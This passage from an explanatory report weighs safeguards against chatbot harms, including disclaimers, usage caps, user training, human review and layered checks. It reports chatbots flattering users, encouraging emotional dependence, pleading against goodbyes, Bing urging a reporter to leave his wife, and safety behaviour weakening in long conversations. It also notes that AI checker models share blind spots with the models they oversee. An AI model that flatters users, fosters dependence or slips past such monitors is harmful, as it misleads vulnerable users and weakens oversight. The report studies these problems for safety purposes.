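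The one-sentence disclaimer did best. With it, the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed rose from 1.17 to 1.62, the trial's only significant improvement in this ratio. But Bo and colleagues compared the ratio twelve times, for three designs on four measures, and chance alone would produce a result this strong in about 0.6 of twelve comparisons. On the jar task, with following advice defined as moving more than halfway towards it, the disclaimer reduced overreliance from 61% to 53%. The share following good advice also fell, from 80% to 74%, but neither change was significant. No design significantly improved final accuracy on either task.

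The trial was also a favourable setting for a disclaimer. It typically took under ten minutes, so the disclaimer was still new when participants read it. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded, and suggest showing disclaimers only when errors are especially likely. Participants also had to give their own answer first, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, whereas someone who pastes a question into ChatGPT has not done so.

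Across all versions of the logic task, participants gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after correct ones. Highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, so a company that used it might lose customers without making the remaining ones more accurate.

Expressing uncertainty in words may work better than showing it in colour. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Because this kind of warning applies to a particular answer, it stays useful only if the model gives it mainly when it is likely to be wrong, which depends on the calibration training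 described earlier. A standing disclaimer needs no such training, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to check.

### Break prompts, parental limits and enforced caps

Time limits are meant to reduce exposure, whatever the user believes about the chatbot. A company can suggest a break, let parents set a limit, or have its software end the conversation.

OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions in August 2025, and California requires such a suggestion for users known to be minors. The closest large tests come from other products. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could bypass by entering a code. In TikTok's own tests, the tool reduced average daily use from about 108.5 minutes to 107, NPR reported in 2024, citing documents from a Kentucky lawsuit. Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014) studied a message that appeared to online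 gamblers after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. With the message, the number who stopped at that point rose from 5 to 45, still under 1% of those who saw it.

A chatbot's break prompt might work better, because a person who has talked for three hours may be glad of a reason to stop. It costs almost nothing to add and may help people who already want to cut down. But heavy users who want to continue are the ones who most need a limit, and they can dismiss the prompt.

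Parental limits are firmer once a parent has set them, and the software may enforce them as strictly as any cap. Tobey and colleagues list tools for managing a child's screen time among the protections that state laws generally require, but such tools can reach very few families. Evan Spiegel, Snap's chief executive, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's through Snapchat's Family Center. That was roughly 2% of Snapchat's 20 million or so teenage users in the United States. If 2% of families set a limit and it halved their children's use, total use would fall by 1%.

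In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Roose, the New York Times reporter, to leave his wife, and users published other disturbing exchanges. On 17 February, Microsoft set a hard cap of five turns (a question and a reply) per conversation and 50 turns a day per user. After the fifth turn, the user had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model, and that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages.

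Only a cap of this kind counts as an engineering control, because it works even when the user ignores it. Bing's users could still get round the limit by starting new conversations. Ten conversations of five turns came to the same daily total as one of 50, so the lower limit did little to reduce time with the chatbot. It did stop any single conversation from going astray over dozens of turns, which has some value, since JCOTS reports that long conversations can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. To limit a user's total time, a company needs a daily cap across all conversations, though the user could still switch to a second account or another company's app.

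The company can also loosen a cap whenever it likes. Within four days, Microsoft raised Bing's limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, and by June it allowed 30 per conversation. That was reasonable if the model had become more stable, but a company selling companion chatbots could do the same under commercial pressure without such a reason.

It is unclear how much a daily cap would reduce dependence. Heavier users in the trial by Fang and colleagues ended up more dependent, but loneliness may have led to their long sessions, in which case shortening the sessions would not address the loneliness. A cap can also end a conversation at a dangerous moment, so a company needs to let a user in crisis reach help before the session closes.

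### China's limits on gaming time

China's restrictions on video games are the closest large test of compulsory time limits. In late 2019, China barred people under 18 from online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and limited them to 90 minutes on most days and three hours on public holidays. In September 2021, it cut their playing time to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Companies enforce the limits through accounts registered under players' real names and identity numbers.

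Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) tested the 2019 rule in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analysed more than seven billion hours of play on over two billion Chinese accounts, using data from Unity, whose software runs many games. They found no credible evidence that heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on at least six days a week, became less common. An account was about 14% more likely to be played heavily in any given week after the rule than before it.

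The data did not include players' ages, which is a serious limitation. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If their share was similar across the industry, the rule could have cut much of their play without noticeably changing total playing time, especially if adults were playing more. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the rule did not reduce heavy gaming overall than that it failed to limit children's play.

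Tencent's own figures suggest the opposite. By September 2021, the month the stricter rule began, minors' share of playing time had fallen to 0.7%. But this figure includes only accounts Tencent knew belonged to minors, so a child playing on a grandparent's account was counted as an adult. Tencent knew about this problem and used face scans to look for such children. Some of the fall must be real, because children without access to an adult's account were locked out, but the figures don't show how much.

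The Chinese experience is most relevant to a cap on minors' use of companion apps. Software would enforce that limit too, and a child could get round it with an adult's account or another product. This would probably be easier in most countries, because companies there cannot check every account against a national identity system. An attached user may also try harder than a gamer to borrow an account on the same service, since a particular companion is harder to replace than a game.

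The results apply less well to general chatbots. A gaming limit interrupts entertainment, but a limit on ChatGPT could interrupt homework as well as a late-night conversation about loneliness. A company could cap only emotional conversations, but the cap would be less dependable because a model would have to identify them. The gaming study also does not measure distress or lost friendships, so even if a limit halved playing time, that would not show that limiting companion chat reduces emotional dependence.

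### What disclosure achieves without changing behaviour

A company that lets customers think they are writing to a person has deceived them, even if they would have behaved the same way had they known. Cooperman (2026), in *Artificial Intimacy*, quotes the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who considers a program deceptive whenever it says "I". If she is right, a notice every three hours is far too little, because the chatbot repeats the deception in almost every reply. A more modest version of the argument supports a notice at the start and Washington's requirement that companies take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot claiming to be human, even to adults.

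Disclosure also lets people choose. Some will prefer a human counsellor, and others will prefer software because it won't judge them. Both need to know which they are getting. For users who already know they are talking to software, other facts would be more useful than the legally required disclosure. A notice that a chat lacks the confidentiality of a conversation with a doctor might affect what they type, and it would address part of Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's concern about intimate disclosures. California does require platforms to warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which at least gives parents information they can act on.

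Disclosure rules help regulators most because violations are easy to prove. A screenshot can show that a notice is missing, and a transcript can show that a chatbot claimed to be human, whereas flattery is a matter of degree. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue under the law themselves, according to Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. In California, users injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Washington treats a violation as an unfair or deceptive practice under its consumer protection act.

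A company may use the notice to pass responsibility to the user. California's law guards against this by stating that its duties do not relieve a company of any others. The European Commission likewise says that complying with the transparency rules does not make an AI system lawful in other respects. A companion chatbot that begs users to stay may therefore break other laws even if it is clearly labelled.

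## User training and human checking

A disclaimer tells people that a chatbot can be wrong and leaves the checking to them. Schools and employers have tried to make people better at checking. AI literacy courses, which people usually take once, teach how chatbots work and fail. Personal habits and tools, such as looking up an important answer elsewhere or telling a chatbot not to flatter, work only while a person keeps using them. Assigned review makes one person responsible for checking output before others rely on it, as when a doctor signs off a letter that a chatbot drafted.

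Courses and assigned review are administrative controls, while users' own habits and tools are the closest match for personal protective equipment. Review can protect people who do nothing themselves. For example, if a doctor reviews a letter drafted by a chatbot, the patient does not have to check it, but her protection depends on how carefully the doctor reads it.

### Errors that trained physicians missed

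Doctors with many hours of AI training should be close to the best case for a literacy course. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations offered to a randomly chosen half of the physicians. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

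Physicians with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The physicians' preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

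All 44 physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. But wrong recommendations still had a large effect on physicians with 20 hours of training, even though they could ignore ChatGPT and use other references. The average loss would be smaller in a clinic where fewer than half of the recommendations were wrong.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested help given at the moment of decision. Its 72 physicians also had AI training, and ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. Some physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged across three language models from different families and shown with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others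 (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Physicians still have to heed the light, but they don't have to remember to be suspicious. The light could mislead them if all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

### What short lessons change

Several studies have compared people who received a short lesson or warning with people who did not. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), final-year school students in Estonia read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limits, then worked on maths puzzles on which its advice was wrong half the time. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people classified invented tissue samples with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one type. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc,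 Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026), French pupils aged 13 to 15 attended a workshop on prompting and judging chatbots, then used one to solve science problems.

| Study | Lesson or warning | When tested | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru, 36 students | Text that took about four minutes to read | At once | Followed 49% of wrong advice and rejected 37% of right advice | 56% and 19% |
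| Vicente and Matute, 123 people | Statement that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong | Same session | Misclassified 13% of the samples the AI got wrong | 29% |
| Clerc and colleagues, 116 pupils | Two-hour workshop | Two days later | Asked a follow-up question 59% of the time after accepting a poor prompt | 28% |

The Estonian text made students more suspicious of ChatGPT, but not better at telling good advice from bad. The small fall in following wrong advice could be due to chance, but the rise in rejecting right advice was statistically significant. Taken at face value, the figures show students handling 57% of the advice correctly after reading the text, compared with 62.5% without it. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, the text would lower the share handled correctly from 77% to 62%.

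The warning in Vicente and Matute's experiment worked much better, and the researchers found no sign that it hurt performance when the AI was right. A general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes had a similar effect in their second experiment, reducing errors on the affected samples from about 30% to 17%. But in a third experiment, people who had the AI and a warning still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

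The warning probably worked because participants who doubted the AI could find the right answer by looking at the samples again, whereas a student who doubts a maths solution still has to solve the problem. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. But warnings do not always help with visual tasks. Peters and Scharlau asked people to classify shapes and spot AI-generated images, with advice that got worse during the experiment. TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* reports that instructions to be sceptical did not improve performance and tended to worsen it. The participants had already noticed the decline and trusted the advice less, so the instructions may have added little.

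The French workshop provides the best evidence that a lesson's effects can last beyond the day it is taught. Pupils who attended also scored slightly higher on the problems, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3. However, the school assigned whole classes by timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Clerc and colleagues also did not test whether pupils checked facts against outside sources. The workshop may have taught pupils to ask better questions without making them better at noticing when a chatbot confidently states something false.

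A lesson can also discourage people from asking risky questions. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, tested a short animation and a set of images on Australian adults without a university education. Both made people less willing to ask ChatGPT higher-risk health questions, without changing their willingness to ask lower-risk ones. Asking fewer risky questions would reduce exposure even if people were no better at judging the answers, but the trial measured intentions, not what people later asked.

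It is unclear how long any of these effects last. A completed trial in China, *Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (2026), could help answer this. It gave some of its 480 vocational students four weekly sessions on a step-by-step method for making decisions, then withdrew the support and tested them, including after a delay. The researchers registered the trial only after finishing it, and the registry entry gives no results.

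### Why people do not learn from a chatbot's mistakes

People can learn caution from experience, without a course, but they may need to find out when the chatbot was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave participants hard two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Participants discussed five questions with an AI assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When they learned the right answer after each conversation, the reliable assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong still persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right was no more persuasive, at 38%.

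Ordinary users seldom get feedback this quickly. Someone who follows bad advice about a headache may recover anyway and credit the chatbot. A course could supply the feedback by asking people to judge each answer and then showing them whether they were right. Jones and colleagues also found that flattery was the persuasive strategy most closely associated with success, so a course should cover flattery as well as factual errors.

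Motivating users to be accurate helps only partly. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment with a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked. People with access to it answered 9% of them correctly, compared with 27% of people without AI. Paying participants for accuracy raised the score of those with access to only 16%.

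Feeling well informed also does not guarantee better judgement. The French pupils' self-rated knowledge of AI and attitudes to it had almost no correlation with their performance. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that people with more AI literacy overestimated their performance with ChatGPT more than others did. A school or employer that evaluates a course by asking participants how much they learned could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

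### Habits and personal tools

Even people who know how to check a chatbot's answers often don't check them. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies users wrote after a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the replies and carried on as if it were right in the rest.

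The 28.7% figure is a rough measure of how often people check. Users may have looked things up in another window, and many answers do not need checking. But the figure also includes people who only asked the chatbot whether it was sure, and a chatbot can repeat its mistake. The answers were also inconvenient to check against outside sources. About 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or another authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address.

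People also seem less likely to check work that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. The share in which users checked facts was 3.7 percentage points lower when Claude produced something like a document or a piece of code. Some users may have tested the code elsewhere, which the transcripts would not show.

Users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of the conversations. People can use such instructions to counter flattery. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested whether teaching people to give them helps. Sixty adults with little chatbot experience ranked items for survival scenarios, discussed their rankings with GPT-4o and then revised them. All watched a video about AI and sycophancy, and some then learned to leave their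 own assumptions out of prompts, ask for criticism and request evidence.

After this extra lesson, GPT-4o was less likely to repeat a user's wrong choices in the same positions. But it still carried users' errors into its advice about as often as without the lesson, and the users' final rankings were no more accurate. Both groups had been warned about sycophancy, so the trial tested only the added effect of the prompting techniques. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat a user's mistake because the mistake is prominent in the conversation, in which case asking for honest criticism would not fully prevent the repetition.

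### Assigned review when errors are rare

*The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (UK Government Communications, 2025) says that a reviewer needs enough time, relevant expertise and the authority to reject an output. In its example, a manager must check an AI's scores for job applicants. She changes nothing because the scores and explanations all seem plausible and she assumes her employer would not provide an unreliable tool.

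Reviewers also become less attentive when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for target objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading a chatbot's answers is a different task, but a reviewer who has approved the last hundred answers has a similar reason to expect nothing wrong with the next.

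With these miss rates, a reviewer of 1,000 answers would miss 35 errors if half the answers were wrong, and three if 1% were wrong. A more accurate chatbot can therefore be safer, even though the reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. But at three minutes per answer, the reviewer would spend about six minutes for each error caught if half the answers were wrong, and about seven hours if 1% were. An employer that sees so few errors caught may cut the time allowed for each answer, and the reviewer will then miss more errors.

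Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but even experts sometimes do. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experienced radiologists had more knowledge to check the suggestions against, so human checking depends on reviewers keeping that knowledge.

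Routine use of AI may erode the skills people need to check it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They compared only colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

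The study was observational, so changes in patients, workload or the choice of cases for AI could explain some or all of the fall. The AI also marked growths on a screen rather than conversing, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. Still, the size of the fall is a reason for employers to measure how well reviewers work without AI. Vicente and Matute's experiment gives some support for a related effect, in which people pick up an AI's mistake as a habit. After the AI was gone, participants who had been told nothing about its accuracy still misclassified 19% of the samples it had got wrong, compared with 7% among those who had been told its error rate.

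Young adults in Milton and colleagues' survey described a loss of abilities that also led to feelings of inadequacy. A chatbot's design may affect how much skill people lose. MIT News reports that researchers studying how people detect false news found that some ways of conversing helped only in the moment, while others were associated with better detection later without AI.

### How far the comparison with earplugs holds

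A poor check, like a badly fitted earplug, can fail without the person noticing. Feedback on right and wrong answers reveals the failure, as a fit test does for an earplug, and it was the deciding factor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Too much protection is also a problem, since earplugs can block a warning signal and the Estonian students became more likely to reject good advice.

The comparison with wearing time holds less well because factory noise is steady, while the stakes of a chatbot's answers vary. A user who checked 29% of wrong answers at random, and always caught the error, would still accept the other 71%. But if one answer in ten accounted for 90% of the possible harm, a user who thoroughly checked only those answers could avoid most of it. Those answers are difficult to recognise, however. The man who replaced salt with bromide may have thought he was asking about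 chemistry or cooking, not about a drug.

Both kinds of protection can also decay. Relying on a chatbot may weaken the knowledge a person needs to check it, whereas wearing earplugs does not make a worker worse at fitting them.

Training has an advantage over an earplug and most of the safeguards ranked above it, because a person who has learned to check can apply the skill to any chatbot, including a small foreign app or a model without guardrails on their own computer. Retraining a model protects only the people who use that model. Training also needs no approval from a regulator or company, and a company cannot remove the skill in an update. The French workshop offers modest support for such transfer, because its exercises did not cover the later science problems. It is less clear whether the habit carries over to a very different chatbot or to a late-night conversation about symptoms.

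### Training and emotional dependence

These lessons and warnings all concerned how people use a chatbot's answers, and none of the trials measured whether training reduced emotional dependence. Beliefs about a chatbot's mind are easier to influence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that short videos could change which mental capacities people thought language models had. Such videos might help users who believe a chatbot loves them, but many attached users already know that it does not.

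Training against dependence would therefore need to address behaviour as well as beliefs. It might teach people to notice when they are cancelling plans to stay with a chatbot, or to recognise the hints and pleas that companion chatbots use to delay a goodbye. This training seems most likely to help before people become attached, because someone who has already tried several times to stop using a companion probably knows about the problem.

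### Responsibility for a design fault

Like safety training at work, training and review for chatbots can shift responsibility onto the people expected to catch errors. The UK government toolkit describes terms of use that require people to promise "I will check my outputs before using them". UK Government Communications considers such measures unlikely to work alone, partly because few people read them. A reviewer with too many outputs and too little time may also have to answer for errors nobody could have caught at that pace. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

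One argument for training is that adults are entitled to manage their own use of chatbots. They may want quick answers that they don't intend to verify, or a warm companion whose risks they understand. Training leaves those choices to them, whereas a session limit or a less warm model makes the choice for everyone. This is a good reason to offer training, but it is weaker for hidden faults than for companionship. For example, the participants who called Cheng and colleagues' flattering chatbot objective could not have knowingly accepted its flattery.

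A right to take risks also does not relieve the developer of responsibility for a fault it could have fixed. It is fairer to judge users' responsibility by whether they could have found the fault with the time, knowledge and information they had. A lawyer can usually look up a citation in minutes, so a court can reasonably sanction one who files an invented case. The developer may still be at fault for a model that invents cases when it could have declined to answer. A patient has no equally quick way to check advice that a symptom can wait, and such advice discourages the obvious check, which is seeing a doctor.

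Reviewers need time to examine an answer and the authority to reject it. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-impact areas, but Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. An employer could therefore comply on paper by naming a reviewer who has neither.

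## Choosing a combination of safeguards and testing it

The hierarchy of controls gives an order in which to consider safeguards. A developer or employer still has to decide which ones to adopt and then find out whether they work. Ziosi and colleagues describe the usual stages of risk management: set the scope and criteria, identify the risks, analyse them, judge whether they are acceptable, and reduce them until they are. Combined with the hierarchy, these stages suggest a procedure for chatbots:

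1. Name the hazard, the people exposed to it and the harm to reduce. Decide how much harm would be acceptable.
2. List possible safeguards from the top level down.
3. When rejecting a higher safeguard, record the reason and what evidence would change the decision.
4. Estimate how much harm the chosen safeguards would leave, and add lower ones to reduce it.
5. Release the product, measure the harm that remains, and go back to the list if there is too much.

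The first step has to cover how people use the product in practice. Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers must consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. The maker of a general assistant must therefore include emotional dependence in its list of risks, even if it never meant to sell a companion.

A written record of why stronger safeguards were rejected makes it harder for a company to start with the cheap ones at the bottom of the hierarchy. A company might reasonably reject a safeguard because it would remove something that helps many users, or because a trial found that it did harm. "Users would like the product less" is a weaker reason, since people also preferred a flattering chatbot that made their judgement worse.

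### A companion app

Suppose a company runs a companion app for adults and wants to reduce emotional dependence. The hazard is the app's relationship-seeking behaviour. Closing the app would eliminate the hazard, but the company rejects that option because most users come to no visible harm and some would lose a source of comfort. It records that it will reconsider closure if dependence remains above a set level after a year. It considers four other measures: retraining the model to stop simulating distress and need, a daily usage cap that the software enforces, a break reminder, and a short course on healthy use.

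A simple formula gives a rough estimate of what each would achieve:

harm removed = reach × use × effect

Reach is the share of the harm that occurs among people the safeguard gets to. Use is the share of those people for whom it operates, because they heed it or at least don't bypass it. Effect is the share of the harm it prevents when it operates. All the numbers below are invented.

| Safeguard | Level | Reach | Use | Effect | Harm removed | Maximum, if effect were 1 |
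|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Substitution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 40% | 100% |
| Enforced daily cap | Engineering control | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 25% | 63% |
| Break reminder | Administrative control | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6% | 20% |
| Course | Administrative control | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9% | 30% |

Each safeguard can prevent only the harm that the others leave, so their percentages can't be added. If the four work independently, about 38% of the harm remains (0.60 × 0.75 × 0.94 × 0.91), so together they remove about 62%. The reminder and the course alone would remove about 14%. A company that offered only these two could truthfully say that it had multiple safeguards, even though about 86% of the harm would remain.

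The last column shows why the upper levels usually deserve attention first. With these figures, 40% of the harm falls on people who never take the course, and half of those who do take it don't apply it. Even a perfect course could therefore remove at most 30% of the harm, while retraining has no such limit.

But retraining may have a small effect despite its high ceiling. If its effect is 0.1 instead of 0.4, it removes 10% of the harm, which is less than half of what the cap removes and about the same as the course. The four together then remove 42%. Such a small effect is a realistic possibility, since the trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that making a very warm chatbot slightly cooler could even increase attachment. The company should therefore report a range of 42% to 62% and test the retrained model first, because the total depends most on it.

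Two further corrections could matter as much. The first table assumes everyone is equally likely to heed a safeguard, but the people at greatest risk may be the least likely to. If those who suffer most of the harm heed the reminder 5% of the time instead of 20%, it removes 1.5% of the harm, not 6%. A safeguard may also drive some users away. If retraining drives away users who account for 10% of the harm, and they move to an app twice as hazardous, 74% of the harm remains (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 2). Retraining would then remove 26% of the harm across both apps, although the company's own figures would still show a fall of at least 40%.

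### An assistant at work

An employer has different options. In an imagined insurance office, staff use an AI assistant to draft replies to customers' questions about their cover. The hazard is wrong answers, and the harm comes when staff send them. The employer can't retrain the model, but it can choose which tasks to use the assistant for, switch suppliers, and require a colleague to approve each reply. The numbers for this example are invented too.

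| Safeguard | Level | Reach | Use | Effect | Harm removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking drafts about claim amounts | Elimination, for one task | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 45% |
| Approval by a colleague | Administrative control | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 36% |
| A more cautious model | Substitution | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 30% |
| Training for all staff | Administrative control | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 12% |

Here an administrative control does better than substitution because it is used more often, as the column for use shows. The office can refuse to send a letter that nobody has approved, much as the Norwegian metalworking company could dismiss workers who didn't wear eye protection. If someone at home were advised to have a friend check important answers and did so one time in ten, the same safeguard would remove 4% of the harm.

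The employer can also keep the assistant but eliminate the hazard from its riskiest task by having staff write the letters about claim amounts. Staff make mistakes too, so the true reduction in errors is the difference between the assistant's error rate and theirs, and it would be 45% only if staff made none.

If the four safeguards were independent, they would remove about 78% of the harm. They probably aren't independent, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. Suppose the more cautious model makes reviewers less attentive, so that the effect of approval falls from 0.4 to 0.25. The model and approval together then leave 54% of the harm, compared with 45% if they were independent. The combination is still better than either safeguard alone, but an employer who assumed independence would overestimate its benefit.

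### Safeguards that fail together

Safety engineers call the use of several layers of safeguards defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains it with the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack on an AI system gets through all of them is the product of their individual chances of missing it. The multiplication in both examples above also assumes that the layers fail independently.

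Layers of safeguards often share a weakness, which engineers call a common cause of failure. Suppose a companion chatbot writes 100 replies that encourage dependence, and a second model checks every reply before the user sees it. If the checker misses one in ten at random, ten get through. But if 30 of the 100 are of a kind that neither model identifies as harmful, such as warm agreement that a user's friends don't understand them, the checker misses all 30 and a tenth of the other 70, so 37 get through. Adding another checker with the same blind spot only reduces the total to about 31, whereas two checkers that each missed one in ten independently would let one through.

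There is good evidence that AI models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models that were more accurate, came from the same developer, or had the same underlying architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. So using a better checker may reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones harder to catch.

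Different kinds of checkers can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated grader and found that their mistakes tended to overlap. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which five coding agents, running on 23 models, wrote 48 versions of the same program. The versions shared a substantial number of failures. An office that has one AI write code, another look for security flaws and a third test the result may therefore have fewer than three independent safeguards.

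These studies used exam questions, grading tasks and code. None tested whether a companion and its checker miss the same signs of dependence, so the 30 in the example is only a guess. The practical response is to combine safeguards that rely on different things. A retrained model and a checking model both depend on trained behaviour, whereas a cap depends on ordinary code and an approval depends on a person. A cap can't recognise a harmful reply, but it applies regardless of what is said in the conversation.

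### Weakening in long conversations

Long conversations are another common cause of failure. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described ChatGPT's "stack of layered safeguards" for people in distress. OpenAI had trained the model to respond with empathy and refer people to helplines, classifiers blocked replies that broke its rules, and ChatGPT suggested breaks during very long sessions. OpenAI acknowledged that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but give an answer that breaks the rules many messages later. OpenAI also said that classifiers had failed to block some content because they underestimated its severity.

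Both layers could therefore fail for the same user in the same conversation, leaving only a break reminder, which the user can dismiss. The people most at risk of dependence may also have the longest conversations. Even a safeguard that never weakens has more chances to fail in a long conversation. If it works for 99% of replies, it has about a 90% chance of working every time over ten replies, but about a 37% chance over 100.

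In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of weakening in nine chatbots. An AI model played users with conditions such as depression, mania or insecure attachment in 810 conversations of up to ten turns. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, and it rose earlier and more sharply when the simulated user sought dependence or glorified their own distress. When the researchers replaced a chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one, its later replies were less concerning for at least five more turns, so a safeguard that catches the first bad reply can also improve the ones that follow.

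OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a test of difficult long conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. This work did not cover emotional reliance, which builds up across conversations more than almost any other risk.

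A daily cap takes effect just when trained behaviour is becoming less reliable, so in the companion example it might add more to the retrained model than it would if the two safeguards worked independently. Safeguards can share weaknesses or make up for each other's, and only testing the combination can show which happens.

### Tests with many turns

Before a release, simulated conversations are the quickest way to check whether safeguards weaken. *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026) tests mental-health chatbots with two kinds of pressure. One follows a planned progression, and the other adapts to the chatbot's answers to probe its limits. The failures it tests for include hints that the chatbot and the user have an exclusive relationship. A developer needs both kinds of test because a fixed script makes versions easy to compare, while an adaptive user finds faults the script doesn't cover.

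*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) describes a test specifically for attachment. An AI model played four adults, including a recently widowed retiree looking for something to do, who began with ordinary requests. Over up to 12 turns, they started to treat the chatbot as a person, express affection for it, depend on it, or do all three. In a control condition, they did none of these. Two AI models scored each of the chatbot's replies from 0, for maintaining a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the bond. One of the two, Claude Sonnet 4, had also played the users. The researchers ran 800 conversations with eight models that were free to use in April 2026.

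According to ratings by Claude Sonnet 4, the main judge, six of the eight models encouraged the bond significantly more under all three pressures at once than in the control condition. The other two were Claude models, which a judge from the same family might favour. *CompanionBench* (2026) warns that such bias can distort rankings when there is only one AI judge. But the second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order.

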